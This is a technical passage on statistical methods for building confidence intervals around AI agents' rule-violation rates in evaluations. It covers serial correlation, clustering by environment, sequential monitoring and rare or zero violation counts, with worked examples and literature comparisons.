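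V² also has a second reading, as a variance estimate of a kind that econometricians have long used. The standard approach estimates the long-run variance by adding up sample autocovariances. The sample autocovariance γ̂(h) is the sum of (xᵢ − x̄ₙ)(xᵢ₊ₕ − x̄ₙ) over all pairs of trials h steps apart, divided by n. Adding them all up with equal weight is useless, because deviations from the overall average sum to zero and so the total is always exactly zero. The Bartlett estimate gives distant pairs less weight:

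σ̂²(ℓ) = γ̂(0) + 2 Σ (1 − h/ℓ) γ̂(h), with h running from 1 to ℓ − 1.

The number ℓ is the bandwidth. Conventional theory requires it to grow with n, but more slowly. A common choice is of the order of the cube root of n, which suggests a bandwidth of about 10 for 1,000 episodes. With this bandwidth, the estimate for the two-state chain is on average about 20% too low when the correlation between neighbours is 0.6, and more than 60% too low when it is 0.9.

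Now let the bandwidth equal the whole run. As Kutta and Shao (2026), in *Anytime-valid inference for time series via self-normalization*, recount, Kiefer and Vogelsang proved that

V² = ½ σ̂²(n),

exactly and for any data. An evaluator whose software reports Bartlett standard errors can therefore get the self-normalised interval by setting the bandwidth to n and replacing 1.96 with 6.74/√2, or about 4.77.

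σ̂²(n) is a poor estimate of the long-run variance. It averages only a third of the true value, and it is inconsistent, like the batch-means estimate with a fixed number of blocks. Kiefer and Vogelsang (2002), in *Heteroskedasticity-Autocorrelation Robust Testing Using Bandwidth Equal to Sample Size*, showed that valid tests are still possible. In later work, they hold the ratio of bandwidth to run length at a constant b between 0 and 1 and derive the right multiplier for each b. This is called fixed-b theory, and the self-normalised interval is the case b = 1.

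Fixed-b multipliers, like Student's t in batch means, allow for noise in the variance estimate, whereas the conventional 1.96 treats the estimate as exact. They also allow for the part of the estimate's downward bias that comes from measuring deviations around x̄ₙ instead of the unknown p.

The improvement has been proved for Gaussian series, in which any set of trials has a joint normal distribution. Shao reports that the conventional interval's coverage error shrinks no faster than 1/√n for these series. Jansson proved a rate of log(n)/n for the self-normalised interval, and Sun, Phillips and Jin improved it to 1/n.

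Zhang and Shao (2013), in *Fixed-smoothing asymptotics for time series*, extended this result to batch means with a fixed number of blocks. They treated the number of blocks and the bandwidth ratio as two versions of the same smoothing parameter and calculated the largest term of the coverage error for the block version. This term is the product of two factors. The first depends only on the confidence level and the number of blocks. The second is the sum of |h|γ(h) over all distances h, divided by τ²n, where γ(h) is the true autocovariance. Positive correlation makes this sum positive and the interval too narrow. The first factor is small for four blocks or fewer, and for larger numbers it grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks. In a Gaussian series of 1,000 trials with the same correlations as the 0.6 chain, using 30 blocks would reduce coverage by about 0.6 percentage points.

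Scores of 0 and 1 are far from Gaussian when violations are rare. Zhang and Shao conjecture that the error of a one-sided limit shrinks only as 1/√n outside the Gaussian case, which is consistent with He and Lam's result for one-sided limits from batches. So the theory gives good reason to expect better coverage from the self-normalised interval under serial correlation, but it doesn't guarantee the 1/n rate for an agent with few violations.

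Bandwidths between the two extremes are also possible. *HAR Inference Recommendations for Practice* (Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) recommends a larger bandwidth than usual, together with fixed-b multipliers. According to their reading of the literature, this greatly reduces the error in a test's false-alarm rate and reduces power only slightly. They add that empirical practice has not caught up with this research. Shao cites evidence that, for a given weighting scheme, setting b = 1, the largest bandwidth, distorts coverage least.

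### What the missing setting costs

If the long-run variance were known, a 95% interval would have a half-width of 1.96 true standard errors. The self-normalised half-width is 6.74V/√n. V averages at most τ/√6, because the average of a square root can't exceed the square root of the average, so the expected half-width is at most 6.74/√6, or 2.75, true standard errors. In a long run, V averages 0.378τ, which gives an expected half-width of about 2.55 true standard errors.

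This makes the method similar to batch means with five blocks. The table compares the two in long runs. It also shows how far each method's variance estimate falls short, on average, in a run of 1,000 episodes from the two-state chain. For the self-normalised interval, this is how far V² falls below τ²/6.

| Method | Expected half-width (in true standard errors) | Standard deviation of the half-width | Shortfall at correlation 0.6 | Shortfall at correlation 0.9 |
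|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised | 2.55 | 1.04 | 1% | 5% |
| Batch means, 5 blocks | 2.61 | 0.95 | 1% | 6% |
| Batch means, 10 blocks | 2.20 | 0.52 | 2% | 10% |
| Batch means, 30 blocks | 2.03 | 0.27 | 6% | 28% |

For the agent with a violation rate of 4% and a true standard error of 1.24 percentage points, the self-normalised half-width averages 3.2 points, compared with 2.7 with ten blocks. Its variability is probably a greater drawback than its average size. The standard deviation of the width is 41% of its mean, so two evaluations of the same agent might give plus or minus 2 points and plus or minus 4.5.

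Using ten blocks is therefore better when the evaluator can be fairly sure that the correlation dies out well within a tenth of the run. The self-normalised interval tolerates longer correlation. It also has no setting to adjust after the results are in, whereas an evaluator who dislikes the interval from ten blocks can try eight or fifteen, unless the number was fixed in advance.

The same trade-off appears when the interval is used as a test. Lobato proved that the self-normalised test has less power than the standard one against small departures from the null hypothesis, and Shao sums up the simulation evidence as "better size but less power", where size is the rate of false alarms. An evaluator who uses the self-normalised test will therefore make fewer false claims that an agent's violation rate has passed a threshold, but will miss more real breaches.

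Shao also tried to improve the multiplier with a bootstrap, which resamples stretches of the run and recomputes the ratio on each artificial run. This raised coverage when the correlation was strong, but it made the intervals even wider. It also required the evaluator to choose the length of the stretches, the kind of choice that self-normalisation was meant to remove.

### What the run must look like

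The interval requires an order in which correlated trials are near each other, so shuffling the results before the analysis can greatly reduce its coverage. Suppose 1,000 episodes come from 25 environments with an intraclass correlation of 0.2, which gives a design effect of 8.8. After a random shuffle, the leads and lags reflect only the variance of single scores, as they would for independent trials. The interval then has coverage of about 58%, only slightly better than the naive interval's 49%. The evaluator cannot detect the problem from the output, because a shuffled run looks like an independent one. A similar problem arises when episodes run in parallel and are saved in the order they finished.

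The process must also be stationary. If an agent's violation rate is 2% in the first half of the run and 6% in the second, the count falls up to 10 violations behind its average pace by the middle. In the two-state example, this more than doubles V² on average. The wider interval gives some protection, but it is centred on 4%, a rate the agent never had. An evaluator who sees the count fall steadily behind and then catch up should doubt that a single long-run rate exists.

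*A self-normalized confidence interval for the mean* (2011) extends the theory to processes with a constant mean whose variance changes over time, provided that the accumulated variance is about the same in successive blocks. When scores are 0 or 1, the rate determines the variance of each score. If the rate is constant, only the correlation between scores can change, for example if an agent's memory makes violations come in longer and longer streaks.

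Finally, correlation must fade fast enough for the functional central limit theorem to hold. Shao notes that the usual mixing condition allows many standard time-series models, including autoregressive ones, in which each value depends on a few earlier ones. The argument fails under long memory, where correlations fade too slowly to have a finite sum. If a common shock shifts all the trials, the interval estimates the shifted rate, as a batch-means interval does.

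### Watching the results arrive

All the intervals so far assume that the evaluator fixes the number of trials in advance. They don't keep their stated coverage when the evaluator uses the results to decide when to stop. Suppose a team monitors a deployed agent, recomputes a 95% interval after every episode, and stops as soon as the whole interval lies below 5%. Each recomputation is another chance for the interval to fall below 5% even though the true rate is higher, and the team stops the first time this happens.

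A confidence sequence gives one interval for each number of trials, and with the stated probability, every interval contains the true rate. The team can therefore check the results at any time, stop for any reason, or change its goal halfway. Most earlier constructions assume independent trials. One by Gnettner and Kirch allows for serial correlation and estimates the long-run variance. Kutta and Shao's construction, published in November 2026, is the first for time series that cancels this variance instead of estimating it.

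It starts with a burn-in of m trials, during which the team releases no interval. (These trials stay in the data, unlike the burn-in that Mizera and colleagues discard.) From then on, the interval after n trials is

x̄ₙ ± q × w(n/m) × Vₙ/√n.

Here Vₙ is a normaliser recomputed as the data grow, w is a slowly growing weight fixed in advance, and q is a constant chosen so that the coverage holds at all times simultaneously. The long-run variance cancels along the whole path for the same reason as at a single time, so q is the 95th percentile of the maximum over time of a ratio of Brownian quantities. Kutta and Shao find q by simulating Brownian paths.

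They offer two normalisers. The forward normaliser applies the formula for V² to all the trials so far. Two running totals are enough to update it after each trial. It needs only the running averages, so someone outside the company could compute the interval from a published running violation rate alone. Kutta and Shao describe a related case in which estimates are published with added noise to protect privacy, and the interval reveals nothing further about the data.

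At any single time, the forward normaliser has the same distribution relative to τ as in a fixed-length run, so it never becomes more stable as the run continues. Over an unlimited run it will sometimes come arbitrarily close to zero, and the weight must then keep the interval from being far too narrow. Kutta and Shao prove that w(x) = log(e + log x) grows fast enough, where x is n/m. This weight is 1 at the end of the burn-in and about 2 after a hundred times as many trials.

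The three-block normaliser keeps the Bartlett bandwidth at m while the run grows. For an average, its square is 1/(2nm) times the total of three sums:

- k²(average of the first k trials − x̄ₙ)², for k from 1 to m − 1
- m²(average of a window of m consecutive trials − x̄ₙ)², for every such window in the run
- k²(average of the last k trials − x̄ₙ)², for k from 1 to m − 1

The middle sum is the one used in the method of overlapping batches. At n = m the whole expression equals the ordinary V². Later, each new trial adds another window, the two end sums become negligible, and the expression settles near τ²/2. Because it no longer comes close to zero, a weight that grows more slowly, w(x) = 2√log(e + log x), is enough. This weight rises by about 41% while the run grows to a hundred times the burn-in. The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far an average keeps straying from its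 mean in an endless run, implies that no weight can grow more slowly, up to a constant factor.

Self-normalisation differs from ordinary variance estimation, as Kutta and Shao discuss, because q accounts for the randomness of the normaliser from the first interval on. The intervals start at n = m, when the normaliser is still highly random. Twice the squared normaliser approaches the long-run variance only when n is very large compared with m.

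With the full bandwidth, the intervals on average get wider as data first come in, before they start to shrink. Kutta and Shao therefore recommend a bandwidth of m/4. With a burn-in of 400 episodes, the windows would be 100 episodes long.

The assumptions are stricter than for a single interval. The process must be stationary with a positive long-run variance, and the effect of a random disturbance on later scores must fade at least geometrically (by a constant factor per step). The two-state chain meets this condition, but an agent whose memory fades as a power of the number of steps does not, even if its correlations have a finite sum.

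Coverage approaches 95% only as the burn-in grows, so the evaluator has to choose its length, m, before seeing results. For a violation rate, the burn-in should be long enough to contain a fair number of violations. If it contains none, every running average is zero, so V is zero and the first interval is the single point 0%.

Intervals that allow stopping at any time require more trials. In one experiment, Kutta and Shao generated Gaussian series with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours and a burn-in of 500, and counted the trials until the interval for the mean was narrower than 0.15 standard deviations of a single observation. The median was 13,177 with the three-block normaliser and 14,689 with the forward one. Gnettner and Kirch's sequence needed 7,396, with slightly lower coverage. Flegal and Gong's procedure, which guarantees coverage only at one prescribed stopping point, needed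 3,000, but all of its intervals contained the true mean in only about 60% of runs.

Kutta and Shao point out that methods that estimate the variance work most easily for the mean, and that their own method is mainly for quantities such as quantiles, whose variance is harder to estimate. A violation rate is a mean, so a team monitoring one with self-normalisation would need nearly twice as many episodes as with Gnettner and Kirch's method, at least when the correlation is as simple as in this experiment.

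## Theory for clusters that have no natural order

Batch means and self-normalised intervals use the order of the trials, but in many evaluations that order is arbitrary. Suppose 25 simulated company networks host 40 agent episodes each, and nothing carries over from one network to another. An evaluator could list the networks in any order. Dividing the list into ten blocks of 100 episodes would split some networks between two blocks, and the interval would depend on the order chosen.

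Cluster methods keep each network whole and allow any pattern of correlation inside it.

### The clustered standard error

Miller writes the clustered standard error as the square root of

SE²(naive) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where s̄ is the overall average and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different trials in the same cluster. The first term is the variance under independence. The second estimates the covariances that independence would set to zero. With a violation rate of 4%, two violations in the same environment add 0.96², or 0.92, to the sum. A violation paired with a clean episode subtracts 0.04, and two clean episodes add 0.0016. Pairs from different clusters don't appear because their true covariance is zero.

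Suppose eight environments have 14, 9, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 of the 40 violations in 1,000 episodes, and the other 17 have none. The first term is 0.000038 and the second is 0.000242, so the clustered standard error is 1.67 percentage points, compared with 0.62 for the naive one.

A quicker way to calculate the same number is to add up the deviations in each cluster, square each total, add the squares and divide by n². An average environment has 1.6 violations, so the worst one has a total deviation of 12.4. The square of that deviation, 154, is more than half of the sum of 280 for all 25 environments. The estimated standard error therefore depends heavily on one environment.

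Miller describes the formula as a "sliding scale" between two extremes. If scores within clusters are uncorrelated, the positive and negative products cancel on average, which leaves the naive standard error. If they are perfectly correlated, the runs in each cluster are either all violations or all clean, so each cluster counts as a single observation. The 40 violations would then fill one environment, and the standard error would be √(0.04 × 0.96/25), or 3.9 percentage points.

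One can also model the correlation by giving each cluster a random effect, as Bayesian hierarchical intervals do. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, shows that such a model agrees with Miller's formula on average if every pair of trials within a cluster has the same covariance. If trials are more strongly correlated in some clusters than in others, the model's single covariance is only a pooled approximation, while Miller's formula still estimates the right variance. Fitting the model can also fail without an obvious sign. In a first version of one of the paper's simulations, the software estimated the cluster variance as zero for weakly clustered binary scores, which amounts to ignoring the clusters.

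The formula works well with many clusters. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports simulations with 10,000 observations in clusters of up to 100. Intervals from a clustered variance estimate had 95% coverage, and intervals computed as if observations were independent had lower coverage.

### What goes wrong with few clusters

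Miller's formula uses deviations from the observed average, which is computed from the same clusters. The data are always closer to this average than to the true rate, so the deviations are too small. For G clusters of equal size, the estimated variance is on average (G − 1)/G of the true variance.

Miller also uses the multiplier 1.96. With few clusters, the multiplier should come from Student's t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, for the same reason as in batch means. The table shows the combined effect of the two errors when the clusters are equal in size and their averages are normally distributed with equal variances.

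| Clusters | Average shortfall in variance | Correct multiplier | Coverage of the uncorrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 2.78 | 85% |
| 10 | 10% | 2.26 | 90% |
| 25 | 4% | 2.06 | 93% |
| 50 | 2% | 2.01 | 94% |

Miller's examples have between 250 and 1,045 clusters, so neither error matters much there. An agent evaluation with ten environments is a different case.

Unequal cluster sizes can distort the standard error far more, and having more clusters doesn't necessarily help. Suppose one environment supplies half of all episodes and hundreds of small ones supply the rest. The small environments average out, so nearly all the error comes from the large one. If its violation rate is 8 points above the population rate, the overall average is 4 points too high. The formula uses the large environment's deviation from this overall average, which is only 4 points, and weights it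 by one half, so the standard error is about 2 points. The error is about two standard errors whatever the large environment's rate is, so the true rate falls at the edge of the interval.

*Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), a guide for economists, describes regression simulations in which one cluster held half of the sample. As the number of clusters rose to 201, the false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test approached 50%, which means that a nominal 95% confidence interval would have coverage near 50%. Real data can be this concentrated. About half of all incorporations in the United States are in Delaware, which affects any study of corporate law that clusters by state.

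Very small clusters are mostly harmless. MacKinnon and colleagues give the example of a sample with 25 clusters of about 200 observations each and 15 clusters of only a handful, which behaves like a sample of 25 clusters. A sample with five large clusters and 15 tiny ones would effectively have only five.

This is why they reject rules of thumb for how many clusters are enough. They write that there is "no magic number" and reject claims that 50 clusters are enough, or 42 (a figure proposed partly in jest). The corrected interval can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favourable cases, and unreliable with 200 or more in unfavourable ones.

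Evaluation papers still repeat such thresholds. *GYROval* (2026), on the cultural values of language models, gives a standard minimum of about 50 clusters, and *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) recommends a correction below 30. Reporting cluster sizes is more informative. MacKinnon and colleagues ask researchers to report at least the number of clusters and their median and maximum sizes. In one of their datasets, which has 51 states as clusters, a measure that accounts for imbalance gives an effective number of about 16.

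### Corrections and bootstraps

The simplest remedy is to multiply the estimated variance by G/(G − 1) and use the t multiplier with G − 1 degrees of freedom. In the example with 25 environments, the standard error rises from 1.67 to 1.71 percentage points and the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.06, which widens the interval from 0.7–7.3% to 0.5–7.5%. This correction is exact if the clusters are equal in size and their averages are normally distributed with equal variances.

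For unequal clusters, MacKinnon and colleagues prefer a jackknife. The evaluator removes each cluster in turn, recalculates the rate, and sums the squared differences from the overall rate. Multiplying this sum by (G − 1)/G gives the variance, which equals that of the simple correction when clusters are the same size. When one environment supplies half of the episodes, the jackknife standard error is about twice that of the simple correction, because it reflects how much the rate changes without that environment. In regressions with almost 53% of the observations in one cluster, the jackknife still gave too many false alarms, though far fewer than the standard formula.

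The wild cluster bootstrap replaces the t distribution with one generated from the data. To check whether the true rate could be some value p₀:

1. Calculate t = (s̄ − p₀)/SE, using the clustered standard error.
2. Subtract p₀ from every score.
3. Toss a coin for each cluster. Heads leaves its deviations unchanged, and tails reverses the sign of all of them.
4. Add p₀ back, then recalculate the average, the clustered standard error and t.
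5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 9,999 times, and find the share of these artificial t values that are further from zero than the real one.

This share is the p-value for p₀. The 95% interval contains every p₀ with a p-value of at least 5%.

Each artificial dataset keeps the real cluster sizes and the correlation within each cluster, so its standard error is wrong in much the same way as the real one. In the example where one environment supplies half of the episodes, most of the artificial t values are also close to 2 or −2 when p₀ is the true rate. A real t value of 2 is therefore not unusual among them, although it would count as strong evidence against p₀ if compared with the t distribution.

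MacKinnon and colleagues recommend using this bootstrap almost all the time, at least as a check. It becomes less accurate as clusters become fewer and more varied. With very few clusters, there are also too few combinations of signs. Five clusters allow only 32, and because reversing every sign leaves the absolute value of t unchanged, they give at most 16 different absolute values. Webb proposed drawing from six possible multipliers instead of just 1 and −1, which gives 7,776 combinations for five clusters.

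*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* used the bootstrap with 22 tasks as clusters, which raised the p-value of the main result from 0.0002 to 0.0018. The conclusion did not change, but a ninefold increase might have made a result closer to the threshold non-significant.

When violations are rare, the coin tosses have a drawback, because reversing signs makes large positive and large negative deviations equally likely. If the average is 1.6 violations per environment, an environment can have 12 more than that but at most 1.6 fewer.

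Resampling whole clusters is easier to apply to other statistics. The evaluator draws G clusters at random with replacement, keeps all the trials in each, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this thousands of times. The library *evalci* (2026) uses this method. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, 1,200 pairwise comparisons came from 200 sets of literature. Resampling the 200 sets instead of the 1,200 comparisons made the intervals for four models 11–27% wider.

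This method doesn't solve the problem of few clusters. For a plain rate with equal clusters, the standard deviation across resamples equals what Miller's formula gives, without the factor G/(G − 1). With few clusters, an interval that takes the middle 95% of the resampled rates will usually be too narrow. MacKinnon and colleagues describe two alternatives. One multiplies the bootstrap standard deviation by the t multiplier, and the other resamples the t statistic. When cluster sizes differ, the total number of trials also varies across resamples, a problem that the wild bootstrap avoids.

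A hierarchical bootstrap resamples the clusters, then the episodes within each chosen cluster. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* describes it as more conservative because it reflects random variation at both levels. For the average, however, the second step counts some variation twice, since the observed cluster averages already include the noise from having only 40 episodes each. This adds about 9% to the variance when the intraclass correlation is 0.2, and nearly doubles it when there is no correlation within clusters.

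### One estimate per cluster, then an ordinary t interval

*t-Statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference* (Ibragimov and Müller, 2010) proposes a simpler approach. The evaluator calculates the violation rate in each cluster and applies the batch-means formula to the G rates, treating each cluster as one block. If the clusters are equal in size, this gives the same interval as the simple correction to Miller's formula, so for the 25 environments it is again 0.5–7.5%.

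Student's t distribution was derived for observations with equal variances, but cluster estimates rarely have equal variances. For example, an environment with 10 episodes gives a noisier rate than one with 200. Bakirov and Székely proved that, even with unequal variances, a two-sided t test at any level up to 8.3% has a false positive rate no higher than that level. The result holds for two or more clusters, provided the cluster estimates are independent and normal with the same mean. Under these conditions, a 95% interval has at least 95% coverage.

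An extreme case helps explain why very unequal variances tend to make the interval too wide. If one cluster estimate is x away from the true rate and all the others equal it exactly, the average is off by x/G. The estimated standard error is |x|/G, so t is 1 or −1 whatever x is, and the interval always contains the true rate.

The guarantee is weaker at lower confidence levels. For a two-sided 90% interval, or a one-sided 95% upper limit on a violation rate, it holds only up to 14 clusters. With more clusters, the worst case occurs when 14 have equal variances and the rest have zero variance. Ibragimov and Müller's formula corrects for this with only a tiny adjustment, raising the one-sided multiplier for 100 clusters from 1.660 to 1.664.

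Having few clusters still reduces precision. Compared with a test that uses the true variance, Ibragimov and Müller's test loses at most 32 percentage points of power with four equal groups, 13 with eight and 5.8 with 16. But it can be much more reliable when clusters differ. In one set of their regression simulations with ten clusters, its false-positive rate was 3.8–5.3% at a nominal 5%, compared with 4.9–14.7% for clustered standard errors with a t multiplier.

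The assumption that the cluster estimates are normal matters more than the differences in variance. MacKinnon and colleagues object that having many trials in each cluster doesn't guarantee normality if the trials share a random effect. As episodes are added, an environment's measured rate approaches its own true rate, and these true rates need not be normally distributed across environments. Ibragimov and Müller also discuss this case. Their method remains valid if the true rates follow a "scale mixture of normals", a family of symmetric distributions that includes some with very heavy tails.

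Violation rates are unlikely to fit this description. If most environments have almost no violations and a few have many, the distribution is strongly skewed. An evaluation that misses the environments with many violations then gives a low rate and little variation between clusters, so its interval is too low and too narrow. Neither Bakirov and Székely's theorem nor the correction to Miller's formula protects against this.

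### Equal weight for unequal clusters

When cluster sizes differ, Ibragimov and Müller's approach can change the quantity being estimated, because it gives every cluster the same weight. Suppose one environment has 400 episodes and a violation rate of 10%, and 20 others have 30 episodes each and a rate of 1%. The rate across all 1,000 episodes is 4.6%, but the average of the 21 environment rates is 1.4%.

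The equal-weight average estimates the rate in a randomly chosen environment. The pooled rate is more suitable if the number of episodes reflects how often each kind of environment will occur in deployment. If the large environment has 400 episodes only because it was cheap to run, it is unclear what the pooled rate estimates. When an environment's size is unrelated to its violation rate, both averages estimate the same rate, and either may be more precise. An evaluator who wants the pooled rate can sometimes merge small environments into groups with equal numbers of episodes, but will then have fewer groups than environments.

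Each group's estimate must also centre on the quantity of interest. Ibragimov, Kattuman and Skrobotov (2021), in *Robust Inference on Income Inequality*, point out that regions can't serve as groups for estimating inequality in a whole country from a random sample of its households. Likewise, environments can't serve as groups for estimating the violation rate across a fixed set of 25 environments. If the episodes within each environment are independent given that environment, the evaluator can instead form ten groups, each with four episodes from every environment. Each group's estimate then centres on the rate for the whole set, and differences between the environments don't widen the interval.

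### Nested clusters

Evaluations often have several layers. Suppose each of the 25 environments contains eight tasks, and the agent attempts each task five times. Miller recommends averaging repeated answers to a question before calculating the standard error, which amounts to clustering by question. This is enough if the questions are independent, but not if the tasks share an environment that affects all of them.

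If any two episodes in the same environment have a correlation of 0.2, clustering by task accounts for only 4 of the 39 other episodes correlated with each episode, so the calculated design effect is 1.8 instead of 8.8. The interval would have a coverage of about 62%, assuming the estimate is approximately normally distributed. Clustering by environment accounts for all the correlated pairs, whatever the pattern of correlation within and between tasks. The evaluator should therefore cluster at the highest level at which the units are still random draws, which is the environment here, or the software template if several environments come from one template.

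MacKinnon and colleagues show how much the choice of clusters can matter, using data on the minimum wage and the working hours of 492,827 American teenagers. The absolute t statistic was 5.4 without clustering, 3.4 with 765 combinations of state and year as clusters, 2.5 with 51 states, and 2.2 with nine regions. The bootstrap p-value was 0.036 with states as clusters and 0.053 with regions.

Clustering at too high a level is also a problem, because the interval becomes wider than necessary and, with very few clusters, the standard error may be too small. MacKinnon and colleagues discuss two common rules, clustering at the highest feasible level and clustering at the level that gives the largest standard error. They consider the second rule safer when the highest level has few clusters.

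Statistical tests for the right clustering level exist, but they can easily miss correlation between the tasks in an environment, which would lead the evaluator to use an interval that is too narrow. Ibragimov and Müller prove a related limit for their own method. They show that no procedure can gain power by using the data to choose a finer grouping and still be valid whenever only the coarser groups are independent. The evaluator therefore has to choose the level based on how the evaluation was built and what the result is meant to describe. Ibragimov and Müller give the example of a random sample of American households from 12 regions. The households can count as independent for a statement about the current US population, but the 12 regions are the independent units for a general claim about how households behave.

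### Crossed clusters

Sometimes no layer of clustering contains the others. Suppose an agent attempts each of 50 tasks twice with each of ten tools, for 1,000 episodes in total. Two episodes are correlated if they share a task or a tool. Clustering only by task misses the correlation between episodes that use the same tool on different tasks, and clustering only by tool misses the correlation between episodes that use different tools on the same task.

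Two-way clustering calculates the clustered variance three times:

variance = (clustered by task) + (clustered by tool) − (clustered by task–tool combination).

The subtraction is necessary because the first two terms both count pairs of episodes that share a task and a tool. Suppose sharing only a task gives a correlation of 0.10, sharing only a tool gives 0.02, and sharing both gives 0.12. Each episode shares only its task with 18 others, only its tool with 98 others, and both with one. The design effect is 2.92 when clustering by task, 3.08 by tool and 1.12 by combination, so the correct total is 2.92 + 3.08 − 1.12, or 4.88. The weak correlation from tools contributes slightly more than the stronger one from tasks because each tool affects 100 episodes. Clustering only by the 500 combinations would miss nearly all of the correlation.

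The smaller number of clusters limits the method. In their minimum-wage example, MacKinnon and colleagues take the degrees of freedom from the dimension with fewer clusters. Here that dimension is the ten tools, so the multiplier is 2.26. The estimated variance can be negative because the third term is subtracted. Leaving out that term avoids this and makes the interval wider. The theory for two-way clustering is also less settled than for one-way clustering.

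Comparing two agents on the same tasks is another crossed design, and sharing tasks can make the comparison more precise. Subtracting one agent's score from the other's on each task removes the part of the task's difficulty that affects both equally. Miller applies the clustered formula to these differences, with tasks from the same source as a cluster. A random-effects model can achieve the same gain if it includes an effect for each question. Mandujano Reyes compared six models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. With effects only for subjects, the standard error of the difference between two models was 1.57 percentage points. Adding an effect for each question reduced it to 1.30.

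## Intervals for rare violations and for zero counts

A safety evaluation often ends without a single violation. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 episodes, 40 in each of 25 environments, and never breaks the rule. Every environment average, block average and running average is then zero, which makes the clustered standard error, the S of batch means and the V of the self-normalised interval zero too. All three methods therefore give an interval from 0% to 0%. Resampling whole environments doesn't help, because every resample also has a rate of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* describes the same zero-width interval for independent questions when a model gets all of them right or all wrong.

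These methods estimate uncertainty from differences between trials, and with zero violations there are no differences. A zero count is still evidence against a high rate, because a high rate would probably have produced at least one violation. That probability depends on the correlation between trials, which we can't estimate when every trial has the same outcome.

### A few bunched violations

A single violation gives the intervals a positive width, but that width is unreliable. If all the violations fall in one block, the batch-means standard error equals the observed rate, however many blocks there are. With one violation in 1,000 episodes and ten blocks, the interval is 0.1% plus or minus 0.23 percentage points, so it includes impossible negative rates and ends at 0.33%. The upper end of the self-normalised interval depends on when the violation happened. It is 0.29% if the violation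 happened halfway through the run and 0.49% if it happened at the very start or end.

For 1,000 independent episodes, an exact 95% interval has an upper limit of 0.56% after one violation and 0.37% after none. The methods meant to allow for correlation can therefore give a smaller upper limit than this exact interval, which assumes independence.

With somewhat more violations, skewness distorts block averages as it does cluster averages, so the t interval is too low and too narrow when a run misses the periods when violations are frequent. He and Lam mention batching procedures, such as Skart, that adjust for skewness, but these procedures have to estimate the adjustment from the same few violations.

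Even when trials are independent, the normal approximation needs dozens of violations if violations are rare. Ashley, Lee and Barden, in *Confidence Intervals for Proportion Estimates in Complex Samples for Performance Audits*, reproduce William Cochran's rule of thumb that the approximation needs 60 positives in 600 trials at a rate of 10%, and 70 in 1,400 at 5%. With a design effect of 8.8, an effective sample size of 1,400 would take about 12,300 episodes in 308 environments.

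Transforming the cluster rates can produce intervals with poor coverage. *Incidence Proportions From Random-Effects Meta-Analyses of Rare Events With Large Cluster Heterogeneity* describes simulations by Hamza and colleagues with 50 clusters of about 40 trials each, a median rate of 7% and large differences between clusters. A two-step method that converted each cluster's rate to log-odds, combined the results and converted back had 10% coverage. Random-effects logistic regression, which models the individual trials, reached 94% in the same simulations, but it has no finite estimate when no trial has a violation.

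### Binomial intervals with an effective sample size

Two standard intervals for independent trials don't assume that the observed rate is normally distributed around the true one with a known spread. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. For x violations in n trials, its 95% upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer violations would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which x or more would. The Wilson interval still uses the bell curve, but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate p instead of the observed rate p̂. It contains every p for which

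(p̂ − p)² ≤ 1.96² × p(1 − p)/n.

Solving for p gives the limits

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Graubard and Korn (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, adapted the exact interval to survey data, with applications to HIV prevalence and cocaine use. They replace n with an adjusted effective sample size,

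n* = [p̂(1 − p̂)/estimated variance of p̂] × [t(n − 1)/t(d)]²,

and x with n*p̂, which need not be a whole number. The degrees of freedom d are the number of clusters minus the number of strata (groups that the survey samples separately), so d is G − 1 in an evaluation without strata. The second factor reduces n* when there are few clusters. The same n* also works in Wilson's formula.

In the earlier example, eight of 25 environments account for all 40 violations, and the corrected clustered standard error of 1.71 percentage points gives an n* of 119. The Wilson interval runs from 1.7% to 9.2% and the Clopper–Pearson interval from 1.3% to 9.3%, compared with 0.5% to 7.5% for the t interval. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals both extend further above the observed 4% than below it, which is desirable for a rare event. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from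 complex samples* points out that the size of p(1 − p)n* matters in practice, not n* alone. In this example, that product is only about five.

*Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* (Franco, Little and colleagues, 2018) compared eight types of interval in 648 simulated settings. The symmetric interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, did badly even with the true design effect. The others mostly had adequate coverage with the true design effect, but their coverage was too low under clustering when a simple estimate replaced it. The variance estimate was therefore a bigger problem than the choice of binomial formula.

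Estimating one common ICC for all strata made the variance estimate more stable and, in simulations by Franco and colleagues, worked better than an adjustment similar to Graubard and Korn's. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, and would use Clopper–Pearson only when conservative coverage matters most. Their clusters had at most seven members, far fewer than 40 episodes per environment.

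Saha, Miller and Wang (2015), in *A Comparison of Some Approximate Confidence Intervals for a Single Proportion*, reached a similar result with larger clusters. They included the ICC directly in Wilson's formula, which for equal clusters is equivalent to dividing n by the design effect. Median coverage was close to 95% for this version and above 96% for the modified Clopper–Pearson interval. But their lowest true rate was 5%, so neither comparison provides much evidence about violations that occur once in a thousand episodes.

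Statistical software includes these methods, but an evaluator may have to select them. SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure* offers the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson limits but uses the symmetric interval by default.

### A zero count with an assumed correlation

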